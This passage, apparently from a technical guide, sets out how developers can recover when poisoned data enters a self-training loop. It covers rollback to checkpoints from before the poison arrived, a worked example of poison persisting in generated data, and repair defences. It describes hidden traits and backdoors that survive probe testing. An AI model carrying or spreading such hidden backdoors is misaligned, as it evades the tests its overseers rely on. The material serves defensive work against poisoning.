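If a new model fails a probe, the developer should keep the previous model in service and repeat the test. The next step depends on which other models fail.

| Test results | Response |
|---|---|
| The new model fails, but the comparison and previous models pass | Discard the latest generated batch, check who or what selected it, and repeat the round |
| The new and comparison models fail, but the previous model passes | Remove the suspect external data and retrain from the previous checkpoint |
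| Several recent models fail, but an older one passes | Roll back to a checkpoint from before the poison arrived and rebuild the later data |
| Every available checkpoint fails | Train a new model from scratch on trusted data |

A previous model can pass every probe and still carry a hidden trait, so the provenance record should take priority over probe results if it shows that the poison arrived earlier than those results suggest. If poison entered in round 4 and the developer noticed it in round 7, the last safe checkpoint is the one from round 3. The model from round 6 isn't safe to restore, even if it behaves well.

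Deleting the original poison is usually not enough, because later models have already copied it. Suppose an accumulating loop starts with 1,000 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. In each of ten rounds, the developer adds 100 clean external pictures and 900 generated ones, which have the same poison share as the pool the model was trained on. The pool then has 11,000 pictures, of which about 896 are poisoned. Deleting the 100 originals leaves 796 copies, so the poison share falls only from 8.1% to 7.3%. A new model trained from scratch on this pool would still learn the poison.

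If the developer can recognise the copies, they can delete those too. Otherwise, the safest option is to delete everything that any affected model generated, including items that look clean, which can carry hidden traits. In the example, this would leave 1,900 of the 11,000 pictures. Without a record of which model generated each picture, the developer might have to discard the whole pool. They should also replace any verifier or reward model trained on the affected data, and warn others who have trained on the models' output.

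Recovery is easier in a mixing loop that keeps no old data and starts every round from a clean checkpoint. One round on clean external data alone, with $s = 0$, removes all the poison the loop was passing along. If training continues from the poisoned parameters, a clean round may leave damage or hidden backdoors, as happened in the earlier tests on Stable Diffusion and language models.

Other methods try to repair a poisoned model directly. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes defences that use a small set of clean data to detect poisoned models, identify poisoned inputs or restore normal behaviour. A developer could use such a defence to keep a service running while preparing a clean replacement. But the repaired model shouldn't generate training data, because any poison the repair missed would enter the next round of training.
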